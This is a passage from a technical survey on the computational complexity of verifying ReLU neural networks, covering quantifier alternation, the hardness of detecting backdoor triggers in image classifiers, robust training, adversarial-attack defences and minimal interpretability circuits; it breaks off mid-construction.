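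The idea of replacing real choices with rational ones predates Sontag's theorem. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition with Order*, proved that a sentence keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of rationals. Their procedure handles any number of quantifier blocks, but its memory bound is exponential in the length of the sentence. Cucker and Koiran (1994), in *Computing over the reals with addition and order*, proved equivalences between quantifying over real numbers and quantifying over 0 and 1 in a model of computation on reals.

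### Finding a backdoor trigger

A backdoored network behaves normally on ordinary images but returns a class of the attacker's choice whenever the image contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. In the standard construction, the trigger is a small patch of fixed pixel values. In Wurm's formulation of detection, an instance consists of a network, a set I of input coordinates that the patch covers, a finite alphabet G of values for these coordinates, a set A of permitted inputs and a target class. The question is whether some patch with values in G, written over the coordinates in I, makes the network return the target class for every input in A.

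Whether some patch works on all inputs is an ∃∀ question. A patch over a finite alphabet has a short description, so an algorithm can guess it. A coNP oracle can then check whether the patch works on all inputs, which is a safety question. The problem is therefore in Σ_2^P.

For hardness, Wurm starts from the Boolean problem

∃u ∀v ψ(u, v),

where u and v are now lists of true-or-false variables and ψ is a 3-DNF formula, an "or" of terms that each join three literals with "and". Deciding such formulas is Σ_2^P-complete. The form of ψ is essential. If ψ were a 3-CNF formula, it would hold for all v exactly when each clause did. A clause in which no variable occurs twice holds for all v exactly when one of its literals in u is true. The universal block would then drop out and leave an NP question.

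The negation of ψ is a 3-CNF formula φ with, say, m clauses, and ψ(u, v) holds for all v exactly when no v satisfies φ(u, v). Wurm's network has two outputs:

c₁ = M_φ(u, v) and c₂ = m − ½.

M_φ, the network from the earlier hardness proof, counts the satisfied clauses when the inputs are 0 or 1. The second output is a constant. The patch covers the inputs for u, the alphabet is {0, 1}, and the target class is the one with score c₂.

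Suppose a patch encodes an assignment to u for which no v satisfies φ. Then M_φ is at most m − 1 for every real v, because the value of M_φ at an input is never more than the number of clauses the rounded input satisfies. The constant c₂ is larger, so the patch is a trigger. If some v satisfies φ(u, v), then M_φ = m at that v, which exceeds c₂, so the patch fails. A trigger therefore exists exactly when ∃u ∀v ψ(u, v) is true, which makes the problem Σ_2^P-complete.

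A robustness verifier decides a coNP problem. Wurm points out that if a polynomial-time algorithm could always find triggers by calling such a verifier, trigger detection would be in P^NP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that class. On this basis he calls trigger detection "provably harder" than robustness certification, but this is true only if the hierarchy does not collapse.

One can always try every patch, with one call for each, so the number of calls depends on the patch size. There are about 16.8 million patches for a single pixel with three colour channels and 256 values per channel, and 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, for a grey 3 × 3 square. If the number of patch coordinates is fixed in advance, the number of patches is polynomial in the size of the alphabet, and a list with one counterexample for each patch proves that no trigger exists. The problem is then in coNP, so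 reaching the second level requires patches that grow with the instance.

Replacing "all inputs" with a list of images also removes the second block. The main algorithm in Pham and Sun's *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) takes a network, a set of images, a trigger shape and a target label. It returns "safe" only if no trigger of that shape succeeds on every image in the set. Since the images are part of the instance, "for all images" is a conjunction with one condition per image. Deciding whether such a trigger exists is in NP, because the certificate can give one activation pattern per image, and a single linear program then finds the trigger's pixel values. To draw conclusions about images outside the set, Pham and Sun run the algorithm inside a statistical test for triggers above a chosen success rate, with stated error probabilities.

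### Choosing neither true nor false

The proof fails if the patch's pixels can take any real value. At an input of ½, both a variable and its negation count as false in M_φ, which can only lower the output. The attacker wants a low output, so ½ is never worse than 0 or 1. Wurm describes choosing ½ as abstaining on the variable.

Take one variable in each block and let ψ be "u and v are equal". No single u equals both values of v, so ∃u ∀v ψ is false and no trigger should exist. The negation of ψ is

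φ = (u ∨ v) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬v),

with m = 2, so the constant score is c₂ = 1½. If the attacker sets u = ½, the two clause sums are α_v and α_¬v. At most one of these is positive and neither exceeds 1, so M_φ is at most 1 for every v. The value ½ is a trigger although the formula is false.

Wurm gives a smaller counterexample, with the single clause (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u) and no second block. His reduction is sound because the alphabet contains only 0 and 1, although he attributes its soundness to the alphabet being finite. Grey values from 0 to 255, divided by 255, also form a finite alphabet, but the value 127/255 gives α_u = 0 and α_¬u = 1/255. In the example, M_φ is then at most 1 + 1/255, well below 1½. Trigger detection is Σ_2^P-complete when the alphabet is part of the instance, because the instance can specify {0, 1}. However, the reduction does not show that trigger detection is hard for ordinary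 8-bit images.

The difference between the two alphabets may matter in practice. Some detection methods use gradients to search for a trigger, which requires continuous pixel values. Wurm suggests that such searches sometimes report triggers that nobody planted because they settle on values that activate neither a feature nor its opposite, but he has no experiment to support this.

Wurm proves that the real-valued problem is in Σ_2^P but leaves its hardness open, noting that a hardness proof would have to overcome abstention. Other hardness proofs can sometimes avoid this issue through the problem's definition. For example, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) includes a polynomial-time test for valid parameters in the definition of a Σ_2^P-complete problem about robust training.

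### A penalty for abstaining

Changing the network can remove the advantage of abstaining. The following repair is not in Wurm's paper and no referee has checked it, but it needs only a short calculation.

For each variable a, let

d(z_a) = ½(1 − α_a − α_¬a).

If z_a lies between 0 and 1, this is its distance from the nearer of the two. For all other z_a it is 0, which is harmless because M_φ treats inputs below 0 like 0 and inputs above 1 like 1. As in the game on layers, call the player who wants a large output Max and the other Min. Each now controls some of the inputs. Let

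F(z) = M_φ(z) + 2m Σ d(z_a),

where the sum runs over Min's variables only. We can assume that no clause contains a variable twice, since a repeated literal is superfluous and a clause with both a and ¬a is always true.

Suppose we round one coordinate z_a to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. One of the two literal values rises by 2d(z_a), while the other stays at 0. Each clause contains at most one of these literals, so no clause value falls and none rises by more than 2d(z_a). The change in M_φ is therefore between 0 and 2m · d(z_a).

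If the coordinate belongs to Max, rounding cannot lower F. If it belongs to Min, M_φ rises by at most 2m · d(z_a), and the penalty falls by exactly this amount, so F cannot rise. In both cases the player who controls the coordinate loses nothing by rounding it.

These inequalities hold for all values of the other coordinates, including those that the opponent chooses later. If Min rounds a coordinate, F therefore does not increase under any continuation of the game, and this remains true after we take maxima and minima over the later blocks. Each player can thus play only 0 and 1 at every turn, whatever the earlier moves were. At such inputs the penalty is zero and F equals the number of satisfied clauses, so the game over the real numbers has the same value as the Boolean game.

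For triggers, this means replacing the output c₁ with M_φ plus the penalties for the patch variables and keeping c₂ = m − ½. If a real-valued patch keeps c₁ below c₂ for every input, its rounded version does too, and the rounded version encodes an assignment to u for which φ cannot be satisfied. Conversely, any such assignment is a patch that works. Together with Wurm's upper bound, this makes the real-valued trigger problem Σ_2^P-complete. The same argument covers every finite alphabet containing 0 and 1, including the 256 grey values.

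The penalty adds very little to the network and does not change the number of layers. A single node in the second hidden layer can compute the whole sum Σ d(z_a), because the sum is never negative and equals a constant plus a weighted sum of nodes in the first hidden layer. The output node receives the result with weight 2m.

The repair settles the worst-case difficulty of the real-valued question, but it does not make continuous search reliable for a given network, because a network without such penalties can have real-valued triggers that no 8-bit image can contain.

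### The example in both orders

The formula φ = (u ∨ v) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬v) is true exactly when u and v differ. We used it earlier to show that the order of quantifiers matters for Boolean variables. Here, Min chooses u and Max chooses v. With m = 2, the penalty is 4d(u), and Max succeeds if the output is at least 1½.

Under ∀u ∃v, Min moves first. For a fixed u between 0 and 1, the largest M_φ that Max can reach is

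2 − 2d(u),

by playing v = 0 if u is above ½ and v = 1 if it is below. Without the penalty, Min plays u = ½ and holds the output to 1, so the statement comes out false although its Boolean version is true. With the penalty, the largest output becomes 2 + 2d(u). Min then does best with u = 0 or u = 1, and the output is 2.

Under ∃v ∀u, Max moves first. Min can reply by setting u to the rounded value of v, which satisfies one clause and leaves the other at 0, so the output is 1 and Min incurs no penalty. Max can guarantee at least 1 by choosing v = 1, which satisfies the clause (u ∨ v) for any u. The output under best play is therefore 1, with or without the penalty.

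| Order | Boolean inputs | Real inputs, no penalty | Real inputs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀u ∃v | 2 (true) | 1 (false) | 2 (true) |
| ∃v ∀u | 1 (false) | 1 (false) | 1 (false) |

Without the penalty, the two orders give the same result, because Min can avoid committing to a truth value for Max to react to.

### Every level with one hidden layer

The rounding argument works for any number of quantifier blocks. We start from a Boolean formula with k alternating blocks, ∃ first. If the last block is ∃, we can assume the formula is in 3-CNF, because auxiliary variables can join that block. If the last block is ∀, we can assume 3-DNF by negating the formula, and the players swap roles as they did for triggers. In both cases, the penalised network turns the formula into a question about real inputs with the same k blocks.

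This network has two hidden layers, but one is enough if every input lies between 0 and 1. For a prefix that ends in ∃, use the clause nodes of Sälzer and Lange's network, where s_C adds up the literal values x_i and 1 − x_i in clause C. Let

H(x) = −Σ max(1 − s_C, 0) + m Σ_Min d(x_i) − m Σ_Max d(x_i),

where the first sum runs over the m clauses, the other two run over each player's variables, and

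d(x_i) = ½ − |x_i − ½|.

When every input is 0 or 1, −H is the number of unsatisfied clauses. Rounding x_i changes each clause sum that contains it by d(x_i), so the first part of H changes by at most m · d(x_i). The change in the penalty at least offsets any loss this causes the player who controls x_i. Under best play, H is therefore 0 if the quantified formula is true and at most −1 if it is false. If the output node computes max(H + 1, 0), its value under best play is at least ½ exactly when the formula is true.

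Both players need penalties here, because abstaining can now help Max. For the formula "u and v differ", H without penalties is −|u + v − 1|. Under ∃v ∀u, Max can guarantee −½ by playing v = ½, but only −1 by playing 0 or 1. The penalty 2d(v) subtracts 1 from H when v = ½, so Min can then force H down to −1½. Without penalties, H has the same weakness that invalidated the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues.

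For a prefix that ends in ∀, let φ be the negation of the 3-DNF formula. The network then counts the unsatisfied clauses of φ, which correspond to the satisfied terms of the original formula. It adds the penalties for the ∀ player's variables and subtracts the penalties for the ∃ player's variables. The threshold is again ½.

For every fixed k, then, the question

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … : N(x₁, …, x_k) ≥ t

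is Σ_k^P-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Taking complements gives Π_k^P-completeness for prefixes that start with ∀. The hidden layer needs 2n + m nodes for n variables, and no weight exceeds m in size, so the hardness does not depend on long numbers.

The problem is easy with one layer fewer. A network of depth one has a single node that returns max(a₁·x₁ + … + a_k·x_k + b, 0), where a_i·x_i is a weighted sum of the inputs in block i. If each block has its own linear constraints, separate from the others, each player makes their own terms as large or as small as possible. This takes one linear program per block, and the order of the quantifiers does not matter.

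A third-level question could be whether there is a patch such that, for every image around it, some small change in brightness makes the network return the right class. The brightness change adds the same number to each pixel, so it enters the network linearly, and Wurm's lemma puts the question in Σ_3^P. The hardness theorem does not show that this question is complete, because the reduction needs a last block that grows with the formula, and the brightness change is a single number.

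### The same phenomenon in linear programming

Optimisation researchers had already shown that a problem with real variables can reach every level of the hierarchy. In a k-level linear program, k players choose vectors in turn, each minimising a linear objective subject to linear constraints while anticipating how later players will respond. In 1985, Jeroslow showed how to turn a Boolean formula with k quantifier blocks into a linear program with k + 1 levels whose optimal value is 0 if the formula is true and 1 if it is false.

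Sugishita and Carvalho prove the matching upper bound, so deciding whether the first player can reach a given value is Σ_{k−1}^P-complete for k players. The problem remains complete when every variable lies between 0 and 1, only the last player has linear constraints, and all coefficients are small integers. The level is k−1 rather than k because the last player solves a linear program, which takes polynomial time. In the network question, the final evaluation takes the place of this linear program.

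A linear program can also compute the penalty. For z between 0 and 1, the largest w with w ≤ z and w ≤ 1 − z is the distance from z to the nearer of 0 and 1. An objective can then use w to penalise values strictly between 0 and 1. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) uses polynomials to similar effect in a Σ_2^P-hardness proof for two players. The first player's variables encode a number in binary. The second player minimises a polynomial that is 0 only if their own variables are binary and select a subset of given numbers that sums to the encoded number.

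### When the order of the quantifiers matters

Swapping the layer quantifiers does not change the value, because each player has a policy that is optimal whatever the other does. In the game on inputs, the best v can depend on u, so the two orders in the example give different values, 2 and 1.

If a question has quantifiers over both inputs and layers, only those over the inputs count towards the bound. For a network of depth 20, writing ∃u ∀v : N(u, v) ≥ t with all the layer quantifiers gives a prefix of more than 20 blocks. Evaluating the network instead removes the layer quantifiers and leaves two blocks, so the question is in Σ_2^P. Deciding questions with 20 blocks of input quantifiers is Σ_20^P-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer.

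The order of the input quantifiers can still be irrelevant for some networks. Suppose the output is f(u) + g(v), where f and g are ReLU networks with separate inputs and the output node applies no ReLU. The best u maximises f, whatever v is. The statement that the output is at least t therefore holds under ∃u ∀v, and equally under ∀v ∃u, exactly when the maximum of f plus the minimum of g is at least t. If the permitted inputs are bounded, both values are rational numbers of polynomial length, so binary search with an NP oracle can find them. Deciding either statement is therefore in P^NP, below the second-level bound given by its quantifier prefix.

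## Robustness and security questions at the second level

In the hardness theorem for alternating inputs, the division of inputs into quantifier blocks is chosen as part of the reduction. In practical questions, this division is fixed in advance, and the quantifiers may range over other objects, such as a network's parameters or a set of its nodes. Each question therefore needs its own hardness proof. In the table, x stands for an input, θ for parameters and τ for a perturbation.

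| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can valid parameters make a classifier robust at a given input? | ∃θ ∀x′ | Σ_2^P-complete |
| Can an attacker get past the Counter-Attack defence from outside its radius? | ∃x′ ∀x″ | Σ_2^P-complete |
| Does every input have a nearby input of another class? | ∀x ∃τ | in Π_2^P, and complete by the reduction below |
| Does a smaller network compute the same function? | ∃N′ ∀x | in Σ_2^P if weights are short; coNP-hard |
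| Do k nodes suffice to reproduce the network on all inputs? | ∃C ∀x | Σ_2^P-complete |
| Is every formula that a network accepts satisfiable? | ∀φ ∃a | Π_2^P-complete |
| Non-interference, monotonicity, counterfactual fairness | ∀x ∀x′ | coNP-complete |

### Attacking a classifier and training a robust one

A classifier is locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same class to every input within a distance ε of x. Deciding whether an attack exists means deciding whether some input x′ within that distance gets a different class, so the problem has a single quantifier block, ∃x′. Marro and Lombardi prove that this special case of reachability is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. They assume that all inputs have the same number of bits and that any two distinct inputs differ by at least a fixed amount μ, as in ordinary image formats.

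Robust training searches for parameters that leave no exception:

∃θ (θ is valid and ∀x′ within ε of x: f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)).

The instance includes a polynomial-time test for whether θ is valid. (The theorem in the paper has "implies" where the proof uses "and". With "implies", the statement would be true whenever an invalid θ exists.) Parameters and inputs both have short descriptions, so the problem is in Σ_2^P.

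For hardness, Marro and Lombardi start from ∃u ∀v ¬φ(u, v), where φ is a 3-CNF formula. The parameters hold the truth values of u, and the validity test accepts only zeros and ones. The inputs hold v. The given input is (½, …, ½) and the radius is ½, so the attacker can reach every point with coordinates between 0 and 1. The network reads a coordinate above ½ as true, using the function

(max(x_i − ½, 0) − max(x_i − ½ − μ, 0))/μ.

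This function rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of μ, and no input lies strictly inside that interval, so its output is always 0 or 1. The network returns class 0 at the given input, and elsewhere it returns class 1 exactly when φ(θ, v) is true. It is therefore robust at the given input exactly when no v satisfies φ(θ, v).

Without the validity test, the answer would always be yes, because setting the output weights to zero gives a constant classifier, which is robust everywhere. Marro and Lombardi note that robust training normally also requires a minimum accuracy, but their theorem does not assume one. In their reduction, only the parameters that encode u can vary. The theorem thus shows that robust training is hard under some polynomial-time constraint on the parameters, but leaves open how hard it is under the constraints practitioners use.

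The paper suggests that the gap between NP and Σ_2^P is one reason why researchers keep breaking published defences. This is plausible, and the paper notes that deciding ∃∀ Boolean formulas is much harder in practice than deciding satisfiability. But the theorem is about worst cases, and no experiment in the paper tests whether the gap explains the failures.

Repairing a network has the same form. In Wurm's version, the task is to decide whether changing at most k parameters can make a safety condition hold for all permitted inputs. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ_2^P, and he conjectures that it is complete for that class. A reduction using the clause-counting network M_φ proves this. The reduction adds an input fixed at 1 and connects it to one new node per variable in u, with a weight that may be 0 or 1. Each new node returns its weight, so the weights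 can replace the patch pixels in the proof for backdoor triggers. With m clauses, some choice of weights keeps the output at or below m − ½ for every v exactly when ∃u ∀v ¬φ(u, v) is true. If the weights may be arbitrary real numbers, the problem is not known to be in the polynomial hierarchy.

### A defence that is harder to attack than to run

Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that reverses the gap. Before classifying an input, the system runs an exact attack on it with radius ε. If the attack finds an input of another class, the system flags the original input and passes it to a slower process, such as human review. Otherwise it returns the class.

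No adversarial example within ε of a genuine input x gets through. If x′ is such an example, then x lies within ε of x′ and has a different class, so the system flags x′. An attacker who may move further, up to some ε′ > ε, has to find an x′ of the wrong class that the system does not flag:

∃x′ within ε′ of x (x′ has a wrong class and ∀x″ within ε of x′: f(x″) = f(x′)).

This puts the attack in Σ_2^P. For hardness, each coordinate encodes one variable from each block:

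| Coordinate | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and ¼ | false | false |
| between ¼ and ½ | false | true |
| between ½ and ¾ | true | false |
| between ¾ and 1 | true | true |

Let ε = 0.3 and ε′ = ½, and start the attacker at (½, …, ½), which has class 1. The classifier returns class 1 if any coordinate is exactly ½. Otherwise, it returns class 0 on the other boundaries and outside the cube, and everywhere else it returns class 1 exactly when φ(u, v) is true. If the attacker leaves any coordinate between 0.2 and 0.8, the check can move it to ½ and find class 1, so the attacker must choose every coordinate near 0 or 1. From there the check can reach both values of v but cannot change u. An unflagged input of class 0 therefore exists exactly when some u makes φ(u, v) false for all v.

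Counter-Attack must solve an NP-hard problem for every input. Marro and Lombardi show that attacking a classifier can be harder than NP only if the classifier does not run in polynomial time. If the classifier runs in polynomial time, an attacker can guess the adversarial input and evaluate the classifier on it, so the attack is in NP. Marro and Lombardi also expect attacks on Counter-Attack to be easy in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε.

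Because exact attacks are slow, one study measured how closely heuristic attacks estimate the distance from an input to the nearest input of another class. It used 2,241 images of handwritten digits (MNIST), 2,269 small photographs (CIFAR10), and networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. With thorough settings, the attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% for the digits and 2.21% for the photographs. These runs and the exact solver together took about 45,000 core-hours. With faster settings, the average overestimates were 4.65% and 2.04%, and the runs took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

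The comparison excludes the cases that the exact solver did not solve to optimality (about 12% for the digits and 16% for the photographs), and heuristics may do worst on these. A successful heuristic attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, but failure to find an attack does not prove robustness. A version of Counter-Attack built on heuristics therefore loses the guarantee, even if its distances are usually accurate.

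### Networks that are robust nowhere

Wurm calls a network universally vulnerable if every permitted input x has a perturbation τ of size at most ε that changes its class. Successfully attacking every image in a sample shows this only for that sample. Wurm proves that deciding universal vulnerability is in Π_2^P, but does not prove that it is Π_2^P-hard.

If the size of a perturbation is the largest change in any coordinate, encoding two variables in each coordinate settles the question even for real-valued inputs. The reduction below is not in either paper and has not been peer-reviewed, but each step is easy to check.

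Start from ∀u ∃v φ(u, v), where φ is in 3-CNF and both blocks have the same number of variables. Add a new variable v₀ with a clause of its own, (v₀), and a dummy partner for it in u. This does not change whether the statement is true. Let m be the number of clauses, including the new one. Each coordinate x_i lies between 0 and 4, and ε = 1. The network computes

u_i = max(x_i − 3/2, 0) − max(x_i − 5/2, 0),

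v_i = max(1 − x_i, 0) + max(x_i − 3, 0),

b_i = max(1 − 2|x_i − 2|, 0),

and compares the scores

c₁ = M_φ(u, v) + m Σ b_i and c₂ = m − ½.

| x_i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_i | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| v_i | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b_i | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For every input, some input within reach has c₂ as its higher score. Moving each coordinate to 1 or 3, whichever is nearer, makes every b_i 0 and v₀ false, so v₀'s clause fails and c₁ is at most m − 1. An input is therefore vulnerable if some input within reach has c₁ as its higher score.

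If some coordinate lies between 1 and 3, moving it to 2 makes c₁ at least m. Otherwise, every coordinate is below 1 or above 3, and these positions determine u. A perturbation can give each v_i either value, so it can reach c₁ = m if some v satisfies φ(u, v). Hence every input is vulnerable if ∀u ∃v φ(u, v) is true.

If the statement fails for some u, the input that encodes this u with each coordinate at 0 or 4 is robust. Perturbed coordinates stay between −1 and 1 or between 3 and 5, where u_i does not change and b_i is 0. Since no v satisfies φ(u, v), the rounding property of M_φ implies that c₁ is at most m − 1 under every such perturbation. Universal vulnerability is therefore Π_2^P-complete for this measure of size, and deciding whether a network has any robust input is Σ_2^P-complete.

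The outer player cannot gain by choosing a coordinate that gives u_i a value strictly between 0 and 1, because such a coordinate is close enough to 2 for a perturbation to reach the peak of b_i.

### Smaller networks and small circuits

Network minimisation is the problem of deciding whether some network N′ with at most s nodes computes the same function as a given network N. If the weights of N′ have polynomial length, an algorithm can guess N′ and check equivalence with a coNP oracle, so the problem is in Σ_2^P. Nobody has shown that short weights always suffice. Wurm's summary table gives the prefix ∃N′ ∀x but lists the class as Π_2^P, which fits the complementary problem of deciding whether N is already as small as possible.

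A coNP lower bound follows from the network g_φ, which is 0 everywhere if φ is unsatisfiable and otherwise takes both the values 0 and 1. A single ReLU node computes either a constant, such as 0, or an unbounded function. So g_φ has a one-node equivalent exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. The problem's complexity lies between this bound and Σ_2^P. For Boolean formulas, Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that finding a minimum equivalent DNF is Σ_2^P-hard. Wurm conjectures that this proof can be adapted to the related question of whether a thief can remove the owner's watermark from a stolen network without changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

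In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the network's behaviour when all other nodes return a fixed value, such as 0. Small circuits are easier to understand, so researchers want to know whether one with at most k nodes exists. This problem is in NP if the circuit only has to work on a single input, because an algorithm can guess the circuit and evaluate it. If the circuit must work on every input, the quantifier prefix becomes ∃C ∀x and the problem is Σ_2^P-complete.

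The hardness proof must turn the choice of nodes into a choice of truth values. It starts from a formula ∃u ∀v ψ(u, v), where ψ is an "or" of three-literal terms. The inputs v are 0 or 1, and a circuit is faithful if it always has the same positive outputs as the network. Each variable in u gets two chains of L nodes, one for "true" and one for "false", that pass along the constant 1. If any node of a chain is missing, the chain ends in 0. An output node adds the ends of the two chains, so a faithful circuit must keep at least one chain whole. If L exceeds the number of nodes outside the chains, we can set k so that the circuit has room for those nodes and one whole chain per variable, but not for another whole chain. A faithful circuit then contains exactly one whole chain, and so one truth value, for each variable.

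Another output sums nodes of the form max(a + b + c − 2, 0), one for each term of ψ with literals a, b and c. In the full network, two more chains and a node that is positive only if both are complete keep this output positive. A circuit within the limit cannot include both chains, so its output is positive for all v only if the chosen u makes ψ(u, v) true for all v. Leaving out other nodes does not help, because it can only lower the outputs.

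Some questions about circuits look similar but have fewer alternations. Asking whether the output stays the same for every input and every choice of k nodes to remove from a given set is in coNP, because both universal quantifiers form one block. Two alternating blocks can appear even when the input is fixed. For example, one can ask whether some set of k nodes includes at least one node from every circuit that is faithful at that input. This ∃∀ question about sets of nodes is in Σ_2^P and NP-hard, but its exact complexity is open.

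### Networks that solve satisfiability

Neural networks can also serve as fast, unreliable solvers for hard problems. Sirri (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, studies networks trained to decide whether a 3-CNF formula is satisfiable. Such a network is sound if it never accepts an unsatisfiable formula, though it may reject satisfiable ones:

∀φ (if N accepts φ, then ∃a: a satisfies φ).

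Sirri proves that checking soundness is Π_2^P-complete and conjectures the same for networks that solve other NP-complete problems.

One hardness proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether ∀u ∃v φ(u, v) is true. It builds a network that accepts exactly the formulas made up of the clauses of φ followed by one clause for each variable in u that sets it to true or false. There is one such formula for each assignment to u. The network is sound if and only if all of them are satisfiable, which is equivalent to ∀u ∃v φ(u, v). A small ReLU network can recognise these formulas because it only has to compare the input with a fixed pattern.

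The opposite guarantee is easier to check. A network accepts every satisfiable formula if

∀φ ∀a (if a satisfies φ, then N accepts φ),

and this has only one block, so the question is in coNP. The difference is that the assignment now occurs in the premise, where it joins the universal block. In practice, one can avoid the verification of soundness by having the network output an assignment, which is quick to check each time.

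### Two copies of a network in one block

Several security properties compare two runs of the same network, and this alone does not raise the level. Wurm treats non-interference, which requires that the output reveal nothing about a secret part of the input:

∀x ∀x′ (if x and x′ have the same public part, then N(x) = N(x′)).

Non-interference requires that N(p, s) = N(p, s′) for every public part p of the input and all secret parts s and s′. An equivalence checker can decide this by treating the two sides as networks with inputs p, s and s′. With no public part, the condition holds exactly when the network is constant, so g_φ again gives coNP-hardness. Deciding non-interference is therefore coNP-complete.

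Monotonicity compares two inputs of which one is larger in a given coordinate, and its hardness proof used the same network. Counterfactual fairness requires that the class stay the same when a protected attribute t changes to, say, 1 − t. To show that this is coNP-hard, Wurm computes

w = max(g_φ + t − 1, 0)

and gives the two classes the scores 1 and 2 − 2w, with t between 0 and 1. If φ is unsatisfiable, w is always 0 and the class with score 2 always wins. If φ is satisfiable, some input has g_φ = 1. There, the scores are 1 and 0 for t = 1, but 1 and 2 for t = 0, so changing t changes the class.

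All of these properties are in coNP, because a counterexample is just a pair of inputs. The complexity can rise to the second level of the hierarchy when the second input is existentially quantified. Output indistinguishability requires that for every input from one population, some input from another gives an output within δ of the first input's output, and vice versa. This has the form ∀x ∃x′, so it is in Π_2^P, and Wurm conjectures that it is Π_2^P-complete.

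He argues that exact non-interference is too strict for trained networks, since almost any correlation with the secret violates it, and that the approximate property one wants instead requires an extra quantifier alternation. This is true of output indistinguishability, which compares sets of outputs. A different approximate property requires any two inputs with the same public part to have outputs within δ of each other. It allows small leaks but needs only one block of universal quantifiers, so checking it stays in coNP.

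### Using a verifier for questions with two blocks

A complete verifier answers questions with one block. As with backdoor triggers, polynomially many calls to it cannot settle a Σ_2^P-complete question unless the hierarchy collapses. The usual way to use a verifier on an ∃u ∀v question is a loop that keeps a list of counterexamples:

1. Find a candidate u that works for every v on the list. If there is none, the answer is no.
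2. Ask the verifier whether u works for all v. If it does, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise add the verifier's counterexample v to the list and return to step 1.

Step 1 is an NP problem, like the search for a trigger that works on a given set of images. Every round excludes at least the current candidate, so the loop ends if there are finitely many candidates. With real-valued candidates, the loop needs another rule to guarantee that it stops, since each counterexample may exclude only a small region.

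The loop works well when each counterexample rules out many candidates, but it can be extremely slow. Let u consist of n zeros and ones, let each v_i lie between 0 and 1, and ask whether

∃u ∀v : Σ |u_i − v_i| ≥ ½.

The network has one hidden layer of 2n nodes. The answer is no, because v = u gives 0. Any counterexample v to u is less than ½ away from u. Two distinct candidates differ by at least 1, so v is more than ½ away from every other candidate. Each round therefore excludes only one candidate, and the loop takes 2ⁿ rounds, or 1,048,576 for n = 20. Recording the reply as the rule v = u would exclude all candidates at once, but the loop stores only individual points.

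Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier in their search for small circuits. They require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the network's for every input in small regions around given images. To check a candidate, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. They can also let the removed nodes take any values that the network produces on a range of other inputs. This adds a second input to the same universal block, so an ordinary verifier can still handle each check.

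Finding the smallest circuit would require the outer ∃ as well, so most of their algorithms guarantee only a weaker kind of minimality. The one with the fewest calls, about 10 for 1,000 nodes, removes nodes in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a point where the circuit is faithful but removing one more node would make it unfaithful. A greedy pass tries to remove each node once, which takes 1,000 calls. Repeating the pass until no single node can be removed may take on the order of a million calls.

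Even the repeated pass can end far from the minimum. In an example from the paper, the output is the exclusive "or" of six nodes with the values

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0,

where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". All six together give x₂, so the first node alone would suffice. But removing a single node preserves the output only if that node is always 0. Whatever the order, the greedy search removes the sixth node and then stops with five.

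This cannot happen if adding nodes to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, a faithful circuit that stops being faithful when any single node is removed contains no smaller faithful circuit, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere. Failed candidates also give more information, because if a set C is not faithful, every faithful circuit must contain a node outside C. An algorithm can collect these requirements and always test a smallest set that meets them all. The first candidate that the verifier accepts is then a smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues use such a duality, between circuits and small "blocking" subgraphs, to obtain stronger minimality guarantees. The number of rounds can still be exponential.

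In the experiments on standard vision networks, circuits found by testing sampled inputs stopped agreeing with the network under even infinitesimal perturbations, whereas the verifier certified that circuits from the new algorithms agreed with it over whole regions. The certificate establishes this agreement, which is the universal part of the question, but does not show that no smaller circuit would also agree.

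## When the polynomial hierarchy is the wrong class

A question is in the polynomial hierarchy if it has a fixed number of quantifier blocks, its choices have polynomial length, and the final check takes polynomial time. Some verification questions fail one of these conditions: the number of blocks may grow with the instance, the numbers may need more than polynomially many bits, or the question may involve a product of two unknowns.

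### When the number of input blocks grows

Suppose a ReLU network predicts how a vehicle moves in one time step. In each step a controller chooses a steering command c, and then a gust of wind w pushes the vehicle. We ask whether the controller can keep the vehicle on the road for T steps, whatever the wind does. Chaining T copies of the network gives one deep network with the prefix

∃c₁ ∀w₁ ∃c₂ ∀w₂ … ∃c_T ∀w_T.

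For T = 5 the question is in Σ_10^P. If T is part of the instance, no fixed level covers all instances. The polynomial hierarchy may therefore be the wrong class when the number of quantifier blocks depends on a number in the instance, such as a time limit. Only input blocks count, since the layer quantifiers can be eliminated at any depth.

With a finite alphabet, such as 256 grey values, the growing version is in PSPACE because the algorithm that decides quantified Boolean formulas also decides it. The problem is also PSPACE-hard if the alphabet contains 0 and 1, because the size of the one-hidden-layer network that encodes a Boolean formula does not depend on the number of quantifier blocks.

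The problem is at least as hard with real inputs, because the rounding argument behind that network also holds for any number of blocks. The proof of the upper bound does not carry over, because both Sontag's theorem and the polynomial bound on the length of the numbers require a fixed number of blocks.

A small construction shows that very long numbers do occur. For x and y between 0 and 1, let D_j(x, y) be the statement that y = x/2^(2^j). Then D₀ says that 2y = x, and D_j(x, y) holds exactly when some z satisfies both D_{j−1}(x, z) and D_{j−1}(z, y). Writing out both conditions would double the formula at every step. Instead, a universal choice b selects the one to check:

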